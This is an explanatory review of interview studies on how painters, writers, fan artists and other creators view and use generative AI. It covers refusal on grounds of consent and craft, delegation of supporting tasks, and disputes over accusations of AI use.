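# Artists' Attitudes Toward Generative AI: What Interview Studies Report

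## What the interview studies are and how they reach their findings

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video from patterns it has learned in large collections of existing work, called training data. Developers have often gathered this work online without asking the people who made it, and many artists bring this up early in conversations about AI. Since about 2021, researchers have published interview studies with painters, illustrators, novelists, musicians, embroiderers, game designers and screenwriters, usually a dozen or two per study. These studies report how artists regard the technology and what they do about it.

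Many of the artists in these studies are strongly hostile to AI. Many also use it, mostly for limited purposes. A recurring conflict is that artists value the process of making art and see AI as a way to skip it. To interpret these findings, readers need to know which software the artists had in mind and how the researchers drew their conclusions from hour-long interviews.

### What "AI" has meant

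Artists made pictures with autonomous programs long before people spoke of generative AI. *Generative AI and Creative Work* (2025), an analysis of media coverage, traces the practice back to Aaron, a program the artist Harold Cohen created to draw on its own. In the mid-2010s a small community began to experiment with neural networks, using DeepDream, a program by Google engineers, and generative adversarial networks (GANs), which an artist could train on a chosen set of images to get a particular look. Christie's auctioned a GAN picture in 2018, but making art this way remained a niche, mostly for people comfortable running code.

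By 2021 simpler AI image tools had reached ordinary users. For *Where Does the Human End?*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025. In the first year the painters knew AI through avatar generators, style-transfer apps, which redraw a photograph in the style of another picture, and retouching features such as Photoshop's Neural Filters. One painter said AI felt like a toy.

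That changed in 2022, when DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which turn a typed description into a polished picture, became widely available. Late that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which answers written requests with text. *Perceptions and integration of generative artificial intelligence in creative practices and industries* (Tsao, Liang and colleagues, 2025) recounts how competitors rushed out their own products. These are prompt-based systems, meaning generative AI that people steer mainly with written requests. The makers of the image generators marketed them explicitly to artists. In 2022 *Cosmopolitan* ran a cover made with one of them and boasted that it had taken 20 seconds. In the same period the public learned that the training data included copyrighted work, and a backlash among artists followed.

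By 2025 and 2026, AI was also part of programs that artists already used. Photoshop has had content-aware fill since 2010, but the newer tools do far more. In June 2026, Adobe put an AI assistant into public beta inside Photoshop, Premiere, Illustrator, InDesign and Frame.io (Adobe, 2026). The user describes an outcome, such as a different background or tidier layers, and the assistant carries out the steps. A graphic designer surveyed for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) had not updated Photoshop "in ages" and kept having to turn new features off.

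Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, found that the people they interviewed took "generative AI" to mean prompt-based systems like Midjourney or ChatGPT. Someone who says "I never use AI" may therefore still use a fill tool that runs on it. Artists' answers also depend on which prompt-based system they have in mind. In *ORIBA* (2025), a study of artists who draw their own original characters, participants gave chatbots an average rating of 4.07 and image generators 3.07, and they disagreed far more about the image generators.

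### Who does the research, and why they interview

Most of this work comes from human-computer interaction, the branch of computing research that studies how people use software and how to design it for them. Sociologists and media scholars have contributed a smaller share. Tsao and colleagues conducted a scoping review, which maps a body of research without weighting each study by its quality. They narrowed 2,393 search results to 57 papers from January 2022 to March 2025, including interviews with seven fashion-design apprentices in Switzerland, 13 screenwriters in Finland and 18 creative writers in the United States.

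Human-computer interaction researchers tend to want to build something, so their papers often close with proposals for better tools. Meng and colleagues, for example, suggest software that would let a painter lock the layer with a character's face as human-only. Jiang and colleagues, who work in the same field, argue that researchers should first ask whether artists want AI's help at all.

One reason to interview artists, even though a questionnaire reaches more people for less work, is that they had been largely missing from the public discussion. For *Generative AI and Creative Work*, researchers analysed 188 online articles and 19 product descriptions from AI companies, and found that the views in them came mainly from journalists and people in the technology industry.

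Another reason is that answers to a fixed question can be ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues asked 378 professional visual artists whether their bosses and clients encouraged or discouraged AI, and about a third chose "neither". The comments showed that some had chosen it because they were getting contradictory messages. One illustrator's publishing clients, for example, forbade AI, while the advertising clients were less strict. Without the comments box, those artists would have looked the same as artists whose clients had no opinion, whereas an interviewer could have asked what they meant.

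*How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (Liu, Loverock and colleagues, 2026) combines interviews of eight artists and hobbyists with a follow-up survey of 159 people.

### One study, from recruitment to claim

Taylor and colleagues studied how queer artists were responding to generative AI. They recruited through a web form shared on Reddit and Twitter, which was open to people who were at least 18, lived in the United States and identified as queer artists. They asked for attitudes "positive or negative", but most of the people who replied had negative ones, so the researchers decided to focus on explaining that scepticism. The 15 participants' work ranged from musical theatre and glitch music to crochet, and only one of them earned a living mainly from art.

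Each artist talked with the paper's first author for about an hour between March and May 2024 and received a $25 gift card. This format is close to standard. For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), researchers interviewed 20 creative professionals on Zoom for an hour each and paid them €30. The interviews are semi-structured, meaning the interviewer prepares questions but can follow up on whatever the participant raises.

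An earlier paper on the Chinese painters, *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025), includes the full list of prepared questions. The list begins with age, years of practice and type of client, then covers which AI tools the painter has used and at which stage of a picture. Opinion questions follow, such as "Do AI-generated works have artistic value?" The last questions are more open, and one asks what the painter would like to say to artists who reject AI. Some of the opinion questions are leading. A painter asked "Is emotional expression something that AI can never replace?" can guess which answer sounds more like an artist's, so a lot depends on the follow-up.

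Meng and colleagues kept their questions the same for five years so that they could compare answers from year to year. Taylor and colleagues narrowed their questions, asking more about values after early interviews suggested that values were the source of trouble.

Zoom automatically produced rough transcripts, and two of the researchers listened to every recording and corrected the text by hand. The painters' interviews also had to be translated from Mandarin, and at least two bilingual researchers checked the most important quotations against the original.

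The researchers then code the transcripts, which means labelling passages and grouping the labels into themes. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, two people spent about a month on the first pass, called open coding, writing memos and meeting weekly to discuss patterns. In the second pass, called axial coding, they put all the labels on a digital whiteboard and looked for relations among them. They found pairs of opposites, such as "art-making as a process" against "generative AI as a shortcut". From these pairs, the team concluded that the artists' antagonism came from tensions between values in the production of art. Such a tension, or value conflict, is a clash between what a person considers important in making art and what a tool, or the way people build or use it, rewards.

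The procedure comes from grounded theory, a method in which researchers build an explanation from the data, using early interviews to decide what to ask next, instead of testing a theory they already had. Taylor and colleagues cite the standard handbook by Juliet Corbin and Anselm Strauss, but they also interpreted the interviews through the work of the queer theorist José Esteban Muñoz. Their main word for how the artists see AI, "anti-relational", comes from debates in queer theory, while the artists themselves used words more like "cheap" and "theft".

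Thematic analysis, the other common method, also begins with labels, but it aims to find themes, or patterns that recur across the interviews, and need not end in a theory. Researchers interviewed 13 novice artists for *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025), then labelled recurring ideas in one round and grouped them in another, revising the scheme through discussion. Meng and colleagues used a more formal procedure. Two of them separately coded the transcripts of two painters, and one person coded the rest only after they found that the two had agreed more than 80 per cent of the time. They point out that this percentage measures whether two people apply the labels in the same way, not whether the themes are right.

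### Coding an invented example

The step from labels to themes is easier to see in a small case. The transcript here is invented, and so is the illustrator.

| Invented transcript | First-pass code | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1: "I redrew that hand eleven times, and around the eighth I found out what the picture was about." | finding the subject by redrawing | art-making as a process |
| Line 2: "My client's image generator does a hand in four seconds." | a result without the redrawing | AI as a shortcut |
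| Line 3: "It's a perfectly good hand. But nobody found anything out." | quality granted, discovery missing | conflict between the two |

The illustrator values finding things out along the way, which conflicts with the generator's emphasis on the finished result. The third line matters because without it a researcher might suppose that the illustrator only thinks the generator draws hands badly.

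A different researcher could label the second line "client already uses AI", group it with other people's remarks about deadlines and fees, and arrive at a theme about pay. The transcript would support that reading too. Because such readings can differ, teams code in pairs, keep memos and argue about labels. For the same reason, one interview is not enough to establish a theme. The researcher has to look for the same contrast in the other transcripts, and for counterexamples, such as an illustrator who would welcome the four-second hand.

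### What an interview study can establish

Interviews are good at finding reasons, and distinctions that a survey's designers didn't anticipate. One writer in Taylor and colleagues' study would never have AI write her science fiction but has used it to edit pitch letters, a difference that a yes-or-no question about AI use would have missed. Interviews also show the range of views. A single clear case is enough to show that a view exists among artists and to disprove any claim that all artists think the opposite.

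Interview studies cannot show how common a view is. Eight of the 15 artists in Taylor and colleagues' study said that they never used generative AI. Even if the 15 had been drawn at random from all queer artists in the country, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 27 to 79 per cent. In fact they were volunteers from two websites, and Taylor and colleagues do not claim that they are representative. "Most participants" in an interview paper therefore means most of the people in that study. Surveys such as Jiang and colleagues' can include many more people, but they also have sampling problems.

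Another limit is that interviews record only what people say about themselves. Meng and colleagues warn that painters may retell earlier years in light of later ones, and that being interviewed every year may itself shape what they say. The reasons people give also don't establish cause. Taylor and colleagues' interviews suggest that the artists avoid AI because they dislike it, but the researchers allow that not using it may also have shaped how the artists feel about it.

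### Three positions

Artists in these studies take three main positions. Some refuse generative AI on principle, by not using it or by withholding their work from it. Some delegate particular tasks to AI, often supporting ones such as references, emails or marketing text, and keep the tasks they regard as the art itself. Others treat AI as an artistic medium, often for the strange things it does.

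One person may hold more than one of these attitudes. Meng and colleagues sort their painters' accounts into patterns of resistance, delegation and renegotiation. They say that the patterns are not types of person, because a professional could use AI for backgrounds under deadline pressure and still reject the idea of AI as an author. One fan artist in Taylor and colleagues' study never uses generative AI and strongly dislikes it, yet thought that the "pretty freaky" pictures from the early generators were much closer to art than those from current ones.

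## Artists who refuse generative AI

The fullest account of refusal comes from Taylor and colleagues' interviews with 15 queer artists, more than half of whom never used generative AI. Nine disliked or strongly disliked the technology. On five-point scales, the artists' feelings about AI varied more than their use of it, so some who hardly used it didn't much mind it. Those who gave their age were between 20 and 33, and the group's work included games, pottery, sculpture and fan fiction. The only one who made a living mainly from art was a game developer.

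She also contrasted art-making as a process with AI as a shortcut. She found joy in "facing a problem and coming up with a solution on your own", and thought this was why AI was more tempting to CEOs than to game developers. She did not seem to mind minor shortcuts, but she objected to people who "use all the shortcuts".

Taylor and colleagues attribute the artists' antagonism toward generative AI to conflicts of values. They reject the explanations that the artists are repeating an old quarrel about what counts as art or don't understand the technology. The best evidence for a conflict of values is that several artists condemned companies' use of AI but had little against a hobbyist using the same program at home. Someone who merely disliked the software or thought its pictures ugly would have no reason to make that distinction.

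### Art as a relation between people

Taylor and colleagues explain what the artists were defending by drawing on José Esteban Muñoz's book *Cruising Utopia*, which treats queer art as something people do together. On this view, art matters for what happens between people when they make it, give it away and look at it. People who don't fit the world as it is can use art to imagine a different one and find company there. Muñoz also sees this as a refusal of a life organised around profit and efficiency. An artist's sexuality alone does not make a work queer art. For example, Taylor and colleagues would not call Sam Altman's AI-generated pictures queer art just because Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is gay.

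Five of the 15 interviewees talked about making art as a gift. One man crochets presents for his friends. He said men in the United States don't learn to show emotion or appreciate their friends, so he considers giving these presents a queer act, even without a rainbow on the crochet. A potter gives friends pots as reminders of the potter's love. A woman who embroiders and writes fan fiction (fans' stories about existing characters) first understood that she was queer through fan fiction, and later contributed to fan magazines that raised money for charity.

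Taylor and colleagues call generative AI "anti-relational" because it supplies the art object without the person who makes it. If art is a relation between people, that leaves out the important part. The artists objected to how companies build AI, what happens to a piece of art when someone makes it with AI, and what managers do with the money it saves.

### Training without asking

The artists called the collection of training data "stealing", "theft", "scummy" and "nasty". A science-fiction writer said that nobody had asked artists' permission or taken proper care of them. The researchers emphasize the word "care" because it describes how these artists treat the people they make things for. The artists give their work away to people they have chosen, which may explain why they are so angry when a company takes it.

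A potter whose remark about the "AI blender" gave one paper its title worried about pictures they might have forgotten on a Tumblr blog from 2013. An option to withdraw would not have helped much, since the potter could not check whether a company had respected the request.

A fan artist compared training models to tracing. Among fan artists, it is taboo to trace another person's drawing without credit or consent, but some artists publish "bases", template figures for others to draw over. Tracing a base is much the same physical act, but the original artist has agreed to it. For the same reason, a model trained with consent seemed "more ethical" to the fan artist. The comparison isn't exact, because a tracer copies one picture while a model learns from an enormous number, and artists can rarely identify what a model took from their work. But the fan artists' rule is about permission, so it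 still applies when the resemblance is faint.

A woman who sells fan art at conventions thought that consent would make AI "a lot more ethical", but she still worried that people would use models trained with consent to make sexual pictures or pictures that demean others.

### Separating the work from its maker

Five of the artists used the word "soul" to explain their feelings about AI. A man who crochets told a story about a textile artist who made a blanket for their baby. He enjoys "the humanity part" of art and disagrees with people who say you can separate a work from the artist.

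Another participant imagined coming across a photorealistic picture online. He would think it was cool if the caption called it a photograph, but he would be amazed if the caption said someone had painted it in acrylic on canvas. The picture is the same, but he has learned what a person did to make it. He said that knowing about AI affects him the same way as knowing about any other tool. His position is milder than the talk of souls because it doesn't condemn AI, but it still treats how a piece was made as part of the piece.

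The embroiderer regards machine and hand embroidery as different ways of approaching a piece, even though the machine is often faster and cheaper, so automation alone was not her objection. She said that people who embroider by machine don't try to pass it off as handwork, but she felt that people who use AI do. The game developer thought that people mainly used AI to "scam" others. Several participants therefore wanted labels on AI images or an honest statement from the artist, and the science-fiction writer was glad that contest entry forms had begun to include a box to tick about AI use.

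Labeling AI work addresses the complaint about deception but not the others. In Document Journal (2023), the illustrator Molly Crabapple questioned comparisons between AI and earlier machines, saying that nobody built the camera out of paintings or took living artists' work to make something that could replace them. An artist who openly uses AI might meet the embroiderer's standard but, by Crabapple's, would still be using a machine made from other people's work.

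### Cheaper and faster

Five participants described AI as "cheap". The game developer compared it to "asset flipping", in which someone buys ready-made scenery, characters and other parts, quickly assembles them into a game and sells it. She disliked making a thing only to sell it, with as little work as possible. Asset flippers do this without stealing anything, since they pay for the parts, and they don't need AI.

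An artist from the furry fandom, whose members create and share animal characters with human traits, said he could tell when an organisation had a Midjourney subscription instead of a budget for an illustrator. He called this laziness and said it was "not necessarily an AI problem". He thought employers were wrong to believe AI could do illustrators' work, and that they were doing violence to the people they no longer hired.

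Another participant predicted that managers would use AI to shorten deadlines, so that a week's job would have to be done in two days. In the survey that Jiang and colleagues ran between October 2025 and January 2026, a third of the professional artists reported shorter turnaround times and about two-thirds reported no change.

Some of the 15 participants cared more about the economy around AI than about AI itself. The participant who worried about deadlines wished artists would focus on workers' rights in the creative industries. Another said that if people didn't have to support themselves with their art, they wouldn't fear being replaced.

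### How artists refuse

The simplest form of refusal is not using the software. One woman called this a "deliberate" decision, because companies had built the models from people's work without consent. The embroiderer felt guilty about once asking ChatGPT to explain a technical concept unrelated to making art. She called it "almost a type of betrayal" of how much she values writers and artists.

Her guilt is easier to understand if refusal is a form of solidarity. Most of the 15 participants didn't depend on art for their income, and they often worried about people who did. One person's refusal costs an AI company almost nothing, but Taylor and colleagues value it because it keeps some art communities going where using AI is not the norm.

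Some artists also withhold their work. The potter has stopped putting art online and shows it only in person, partly for fear of AI and partly for fear that a fast-fashion brand will copy it. This protects the work but hides it from nearly everybody who might have liked it. The embroiderer had seen writers post requests not to scrape their fan fiction (copy it automatically into training data), but she doubted that the requests would stop anyone. The researchers are hardly more hopeful about robots.txt, a formal version of such a request, in which a website lists the pages that automated programs should leave alone. Companies mostly comply out of custom, since the law seldom requires it.

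Artists also call out AI pictures that other people have posted as their own. Participants described counting the fingers on painted hands and looking for other errors. The embroiderer often saw AI fan art only because somebody had reposted it with a list of the signs that it was AI-generated.

### Accusations and proof

The fan artist doubted that people can reliably tell when a human made a picture, and there is good evidence for this. Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026), in *But Can You Draw It Live?*, a study of disputes over AI in a Chinese art community, cite an online experiment in which 12,500 people judged correctly about 62 per cent of the time. If one picture in ten on a website came from AI, and a viewer judged both kinds with that accuracy, then out of 100 pictures the viewer would correctly suspect about six of the ten AI images and wrongly suspect about 34 of the other 90.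 More than four in five of the viewer's suspicions would be wrong. Real accusers should do better, since many keep quiet until they see an obvious sign of AI, but they can still do a lot of damage to artists in good faith.

Accusations of using AI were rare in art forums at first. In *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits*, Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2024) examined 57 art forums on Reddit up to the end of 2023. Pictures that posters labelled as AI and pictures that commenters suspected of being AI together made up less than 0.5 per cent of image posts. Labelled AI pictures peaked in August 2022 and then declined, while accusations were more persistent. The comments also grew more hostile, especially in forums that had no explicit rule about AI. The researchers did not try to establish which accusations were true.

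More recent accounts describe how being accused of using AI can harm an artist. One illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that art directors blacklist anyone they catch with AI art. In *Not Everything is AI Art* (October 2026), the musician and YouTuber Benn Jordan said viewers had mistaken a comic-book illustrator's drawings in one of his videos for AI pictures. Jordan gave only the illustrator's first name, because full credit might have harmed the illustrator's reputation. He also admitted that a couple of AI images had slipped into earlier videos through licensed files, so viewers had some reason to be suspicious, though they were wrong about this illustrator.

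Artists have responded by collecting proof that they made their work themselves. The embroiderer's friends record time-lapse videos of themselves drawing, and a respondent in Jiang and colleagues' survey now records the making of most pieces. Some of the embroiderer's friends also try to draw in a more distinctive style. The digital painter David Revoy, in *My brushstrokes against AI-art*, considers leaving brushstrokes visible as a "human signature". A distinctive style may help an artist who keeps to it, but among the Chinese artists a sudden change of style was a reason for suspicion. Shen and colleagues worry that this discourages artists from experimenting.

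Researchers studied a community that buys and sells commissioned pictures of anime-style characters. Its members have largely stopped trusting recordings, because AI can now fake them, and have developed a kind of trial called an AI *duidu*, or AI bet. An accuser challenges an artist, and the two agree on terms and usually on a stake, often two or three times the artist's price for a commission. A third person holds the money. The artist then draws a new picture on a livestream, typically for about two hours. The accuser often reveals the subject only after the stream has begun. Recognised artists and experienced buyers compare the new picture and the way the artist drew it with the disputed one, and vote on whether the artist had used AI. In one case, 157 of 202 voters decided that the artist had.

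The voters see whether the artist can draw, which doesn't settle whether the disputed picture was made with AI. An artist who used AI to save time on a picture they could have painted by hand may pass, while a nervous artist who works slowly may fail. Shen and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had taken part in these bets, only three of them as accused artists. None of the 17 had been in a bet that the artist won. One participant guessed that artists had successfully defended themselves perhaps ten or twenty times in all. Another explained the imbalance by saying that people seldom challenge artists whose work has no visible problems. That may be true, but voters who were too ready to convict would produce the same record.

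One accused artist drew for four hours after a full day's work while viewers mocked the early stages. Some artists avoided correcting lines on camera because it might look suspicious. Another accused artist expected to win by finishing the drawing and learned the actual rule only after losing. A third reported the harassment that followed to the police, who opened a case.

Taylor and colleagues sympathise with artists who want AI images labelled, but they warn that compulsory proof would take away artists' freedom to keep their work private. In the Chinese bets, one accused artist refused to show their hands and surroundings on camera because the demand felt degrading. Call-outs began as a way to defend human artists, but those artists end up having to prove that they made their own work.

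### What refusers still allow

Few of the 15 rejected AI in every circumstance. Several thought private use was acceptable, or at least much less troubling than use for profit. The embroiderer said that using AI for one's own purposes was perhaps fine, but that she felt far less comfortable if it took away jobs or made somebody money. The science-fiction writer had few objections to private use, or to public use that made no money, but wanted more regulation and openness once profit was involved.

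They were also less critical of using AI for supporting tasks. The same writer has used it to edit pitch letters and to look things up before she starts a story. Even the woman who said she deliberately does not use AI thought film animators could reasonably use it if it made "a job just a bit easier".

The remaining exception was for pictures that nobody would mistake for a person's work. Some participants liked surreal or glitchy images, and the artist from the furry fandom was most interested in AI where it was least human. He thought it was hard to make anything good with AI at present because companies promote it as a substitute for human creativity. One man enjoyed data poisoning, in which artists alter their pictures to spoil a model's training. Most people do this to keep companies from using their work, but he was looking forward to the odd results.

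### The earlier rejection of image generators

Artists had organised against image generators well before these interviews. In 2022, according to Green European Journal, thousands of them filled ArtStation, a website where artists and designers show their portfolios, with banners reading "NO TO AI GENERATED IMAGES". The argument there was still going in September 2026, when Foley reported in *ArtStation is taking action against AI art* that the site was moving against AI-generated images.

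In *Art in the Machine* (2023), Allred and Aragon asked why online artist communities had largely rejected image generators after embracing other technologies. They argued that these communities work much like transformative fandom, in which fans make new stories and pictures out of existing ones. They identified accessibility, distributed mentoring (learning from many people's small pieces of advice), a gift economy and authenticity as the values that hold such communities together, and argued that advocates of image generators promoted fundamentally different values.

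Accessibility is the surprising item, because promoters also say that AI opens art to everyone. The two sides may mean different things by the word, with promoters thinking of the finished picture a beginner can get from an image generator and the artists thinking of a community the beginner can learn from.

Allred and Aragon did not set out to study queer artists, but they arrived at much of Taylor and colleagues' relational view. At least six of Taylor and colleagues' 15 queer artists belonged to fan communities like those Allred and Aragon studied, where making money from one's work can carry a stigma. The habit of treating art as a gift may therefore owe as much to fandom as to being queer. Taylor and colleagues allow for this when they say that their findings probably transfer best to communities that value relationships and dislike capitalism, such as fandom.

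### Does refusal need a political explanation?

Much of what the 15 artists said could be explained more simply by their enjoyment of making things and their dislike of being deceived. We don't need a theory of capitalism to explain the game developer's pleasure in solving a problem or amazement at a photorealistic acrylic painting. The researchers also asked more about values as the interviews went on, which gave later participants more occasion to talk in those terms.

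Other artists have given similar reasons without making a political argument. In *Confrontation or Acceptance* (2024), a study of novice visual artists, those who rejected AI said that it took other artists' work without permission, lacked originality and made art too easy. They also felt that a picture made with AI contained none of their own effort or ideas. Some added that they think while they draw, so a tool that completes the picture at once gives them no chance to think. Apart from the complaint about permission, these reasons would apply even to someone who never showed their drawings to anyone.

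Johnston and Thue (2024), in *Understanding Visual Artists' Values and Attitudes towards Collaboration, Technology, and AI*, surveyed 89 visual artists with an average age of about 44 and interviewed 30 of them. Around a quarter of those surveyed were not interested in working with other artists. Some interviewees loved company, and others did not. None of the 30 mentioned wanting a system that would produce an entire finished piece for them. Evidently, even artists who don't see art as communal can have no use for such a system.

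The anti-capitalist reading fits the Chinese commission community less well, because that community is a market. Its members strongly discourage AI, and they worry most that somebody will sell a generated picture as the product of hours of hand drawing. Shen and colleagues interpret this hostility as collective self-protection and as a way of telling insiders from outsiders. These artists and buyers accept the sale of art, but they want the price to reflect the work of drawing by hand, as it used to. The professionals whom Jiang and colleagues surveyed also make a living by selling art, which is the main source of income for three-quarters of them, and 85 per cent never use generative AI in their work.

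Still, the relational reading explains some of what Taylor and colleagues heard better than the plainer one about craft or honesty. Some artists considered the same picture harmless on a hobbyist's computer but wrong in an advertisement. Some who earned little or nothing from art worried a lot about those who do, or felt guilty for asking a chatbot a technical question. In all these cases, the artists were thinking about what happens to other people.

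The anti-capitalist part of the reading has narrower support. A few participants clearly hold it, such as the one who wanted to talk about workers' rights. But the common complaint of "theft" treats a picture as property, which fits awkwardly with anti-capitalism. Pol Clarissou, a critic writing from the left, calls the reaction of many online artists reactionary and blames "petty bourgeois" attitudes, a Marxist term for the outlook of small owners who work for themselves. That description suits an illustrator guarding a portfolio better than an employee whose manager has cut the deadline from a week to two days, and Taylor and colleagues' participants spoke up for both.

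Interviewers could separate these motives by asking refusers about a free model that a cooperative of artists had trained on its own members' pictures. Refusers who object mainly to exploitation should have little against it, while those who object to skipping the work should still not want to use it. The fan artist's remark that training with consent would be "more ethical" addresses only the first objection, since a person can think a tool ethical and still prefer to draw.

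## Artists who give AI some tasks and keep others

Many artists use AI for part of their work despite doubts about how companies built it. *From Pen to Prompt* (Guo, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 creative writers who used AI regularly. These writers worried about training data, the environment and pay for authors, and many weighed those worries against what AI let them get done.

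Even many artists who refuse AI accept that making art involves many tasks and that few artists value them all equally. The science-fiction writer in Taylor and colleagues' study treats pitch letters as a supporting task and her stories as the core task, the art itself, so she gives up nothing she cares about when AI edits the letters. If AI can do the supporting tasks without harming the core ones, artists can keep what matters to them by limiting AI to the supporting tasks. This works only if they know which tasks are core and stick to that limit.

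### Eighteen writers who already used AI

Between November 2023 and July 2024, Guo and colleagues spent 90 minutes on Zoom with each writer. For about half an hour of that, they watched the writer work on a real project with whatever AI programs the writer normally used. The writers shared their screens and thought aloud, and the interviewer sometimes asked questions such as "what made you accept this suggestion?" One writer sent a recording instead.

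The observed sessions add evidence to the writers' own accounts, but they don't quite show normal practice. A writer who has to explain why they accepted a sentence has a reason to think harder about it than they would alone. Most of the writers felt the sessions were typical of their work or explained what they would have done slightly differently.

The researchers found the writers through AI-focused forums, university mailing lists and referrals. Each had used AI for at least a month or had finished a piece with it. They wrote novels, short stories, fan fiction, poems, lyrics and personal essays, and half had no formal training in writing. The researchers excluded people who don't use AI, so the study can't show how many writers tried this way of working and gave it up.

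Guo and colleagues identified four values that the writers wanted to protect. Authenticity means the writing comes from the writer and sounds like them. Ownership means the writer feels the text is theirs and controls how it is produced. Creativity means the writer expresses themselves distinctively. Craftsmanship covers the intention, effort and skill that go into good writing. One novelist said AI would only "extrapolate your foolishness" if you weren't already a good writer by hand.

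These values can conflict. A fantasy novelist estimated AI's share of their text at 30 to 35 per cent, partly because the software was so good at imitating and extending their style. The more closely the text matched that style, the less the novelist felt it was their own.

### Writing a song with ChatGPT

In one of the clearest sessions, a songwriter who had been writing for more than ten years and using AI for about a year and a half began a new song. They had a general topic but no definite idea of what the song would say, and they kept ChatGPT in one browser tab and the lyrics in another.

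The songwriter first asked ChatGPT for themes, characters and settings that might suit the topic. They didn't expect much from the answers but said they could usually "run with" whatever came back. One phrase caught their attention and became the song's title. They also used ChatGPT to restructure verses. They limited themselves to a few generated lines and said that beyond that, they became uncomfortable about "how much am I losing myself".

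Guo and colleagues describe a general pattern behind sessions like this one. Whenever writers might turn to AI, they ask themselves whether they know what they want. If they don't, they may ask AI for material, choose from it and perhaps ask again to make the idea clearer. If they do, they ask themselves whether they know how to say it. Writers who know both usually carry on without AI. The songwriter didn't know what they wanted at the start, so they used ChatGPT to explore. Once they had a title, they could judge other ideas against it.

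With each request, the writer also makes smaller decisions about how to word it, whether the result is useful, whether to try again, and whether to take the words or only an idea they suggested. The researchers point to these decisions in response to the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who argues that people make very few choices when they prompt an AI. But the choices are of a different kind, since the songwriter was often picking from a list instead of looking for a phrase.

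### Why writers stop in different places

Four of the observed writers show how much the division of work can vary.

| Writer | Left to AI | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Personal essayist | Research; themes and styles to explore | Every line of the text |
| Short-story writer | Combining fragments of ideas; fleshing out characters' motives | Every full sentence |
| Fan-fiction writer | Continuing the story from where it stops | Direction of dialogue and pacing; fixing the logic |
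| Romance novelist | Rewording plot points; drafting prose | The premise; editing the draft |

Whether a task in the table is core or supporting depends on the artist. Writing sentences is core for the short-story writer, who enjoys it, while the romance novelist lets AI write many of the sentences and feels ownership of the story's premise instead.

Guo and colleagues found that writers' weaknesses only partly explained which tasks they gave to AI. Several experienced writers used it for things they did well but found tedious. Some hobbyist essayists refused help even with things they struggled with, because they were afraid of losing their voice. A novelist who burned out on description went three books without giving one main character a hair colour. AI let this novelist "indulge my childhood dream" of being a writer who sets a beautiful scene.

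The essayist and the fan-fiction writer both cared a great deal about ownership, but the essayist refused to use any AI-generated text, while the fan-fiction writer used a lot of it. The essayist likes to treat AI as a human being and felt unable to credit ChatGPT properly for a line. The fan-fiction writer sees the software as an actor and themselves as the director, who doesn't speak the lines but still feels that the film is theirs.

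Guo and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which writers' values shape their relationship with AI, which in turn shapes their working strategy. Writers who value ownership tend to see AI as an assistant or a tool, so they give it narrow, well-defined jobs. Writers who see it as a collaborator are more open to its ideas. The relationship can change within a single session, as it did for one novelist who treated AI as a tool, a fellow writer and an editor. The influence also runs the other way, because a strategy that goes badly can remind writers what they value.

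The model fits these two writers, but they also worked in different genres, which could explain the difference between them. The personal essayists in the study were the strictest about keeping AI out of their text. Someone writing about their own life may have more to lose by using a sentence they didn't write than someone writing about another author's characters.

### What makes the text the writer's own

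The fantasy novelist's estimate of 30 to 35 per cent raises the question of how much AI a text can contain and still belong to its author. Hwang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 19 professional writers this question between June and October 2023 for *It was 80% me, 20% AI*. Each writer produced two passages of about 200 words in an editor connected to GPT-4. The writers could press a key to see a handful of suggested next sentences, which they could accept, change or reject. For one passage, the researchers gave the model a sample of the writer's own work to imitate. The writers didn't know which passage this was until they had finished both.

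Most of them thought authenticity depended less on a recognisable style than on what they had lived through and what they put into the writing. An Asian American romance writer thought ChatGPT could assemble a story about Asian American experience from online sources, but doubted it would be authentic. A screenwriter compared writing to a tree, in which the trunk is an idea anyone can have and authenticity is "your own personal branch".

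Even so, most of the writers thought that work written with AI could be authentic if they contributed more than the AI did. They didn't judge their contribution by counting words, although the paper's title suggests they did. One described the real contribution as "content gatekeeping", meaning deciding what goes into the text, no matter who or what first produced the words.

This test is generous on its own, because an editor who cuts and approves somebody else's novel is also a gatekeeper, and nobody thinks the editor wrote it. The writers had other conditions that make the test stricter. Nearly all of them said they seldom start without some idea of what they want, and they thought a writer who started without one would be easier for AI to influence. Most found AI least harmful in the "fuzzy area" between a first idea and a developed one, when its suggestions help the writer think and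 needn't end up on the page. Some wanted help mainly before and after writing, with research or feedback on a draft. They were also more relaxed about using AI for whole jobs that "require less authenticity", such as blog posts promoting products.

Most writers preferred the version of the software that imitated them, but many thought they had contributed less when using it. The editor's logs don't support this as a general rule, since on average the writers accepted suggestions about equally often from both versions. But one writer accepted 71 per cent of the imitating version's suggestions and 20 per cent of the other's, and another accepted 67 and 41 per cent. Some people may find it harder to reject suggestions from software that sounds like them.

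Hwang and colleagues also showed passages by six of the writers to 30 keen readers. The readers liked the passages about equally, whether or not the writer had used AI, and couldn't reliably pick out the parts that came from it. They did rate the unaided passages as more likely to have been written by a person alone, giving them an average of 3.73 on a five-point scale, compared with about 3 for the others. The writers had all expected some readers to disapprove, but these readers mostly didn't. However, they were reading short passages by strangers, so the study is a weak test of how a novelist's own readers would react.

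### Disabled artists

An artist who uses AI for a task may be unable to do it unaided, so using AI isn't always a shortcut. The fantasy novelist has carpal tunnel syndrome, a painful hand and wrist condition, and uses AI to write first drafts. They had considered hiring a co-author or a ghostwriter, and said AI made them feel that "I can actually write again". Their alternatives were a book written partly or wholly by someone else, or no book. An artist who refuses to use AI could object that a ghostwriter would have agreed to the job and been paid, unlike the authors whose work went into the training data. That objection is serious, but it concerns consent and payment rather than skipping the work.

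For *Painting with Cameras and Drawing with Text* (2024), Bennett, Shelby and colleagues interviewed ten disabled artists in the United States, whose media ranged from audio engineering to leatherwork. Some used generative AI and others had decided against it. Each artist brought two or three projects and described them from start to finish, including how they had made the work accessible to themselves, collaborators and audiences.

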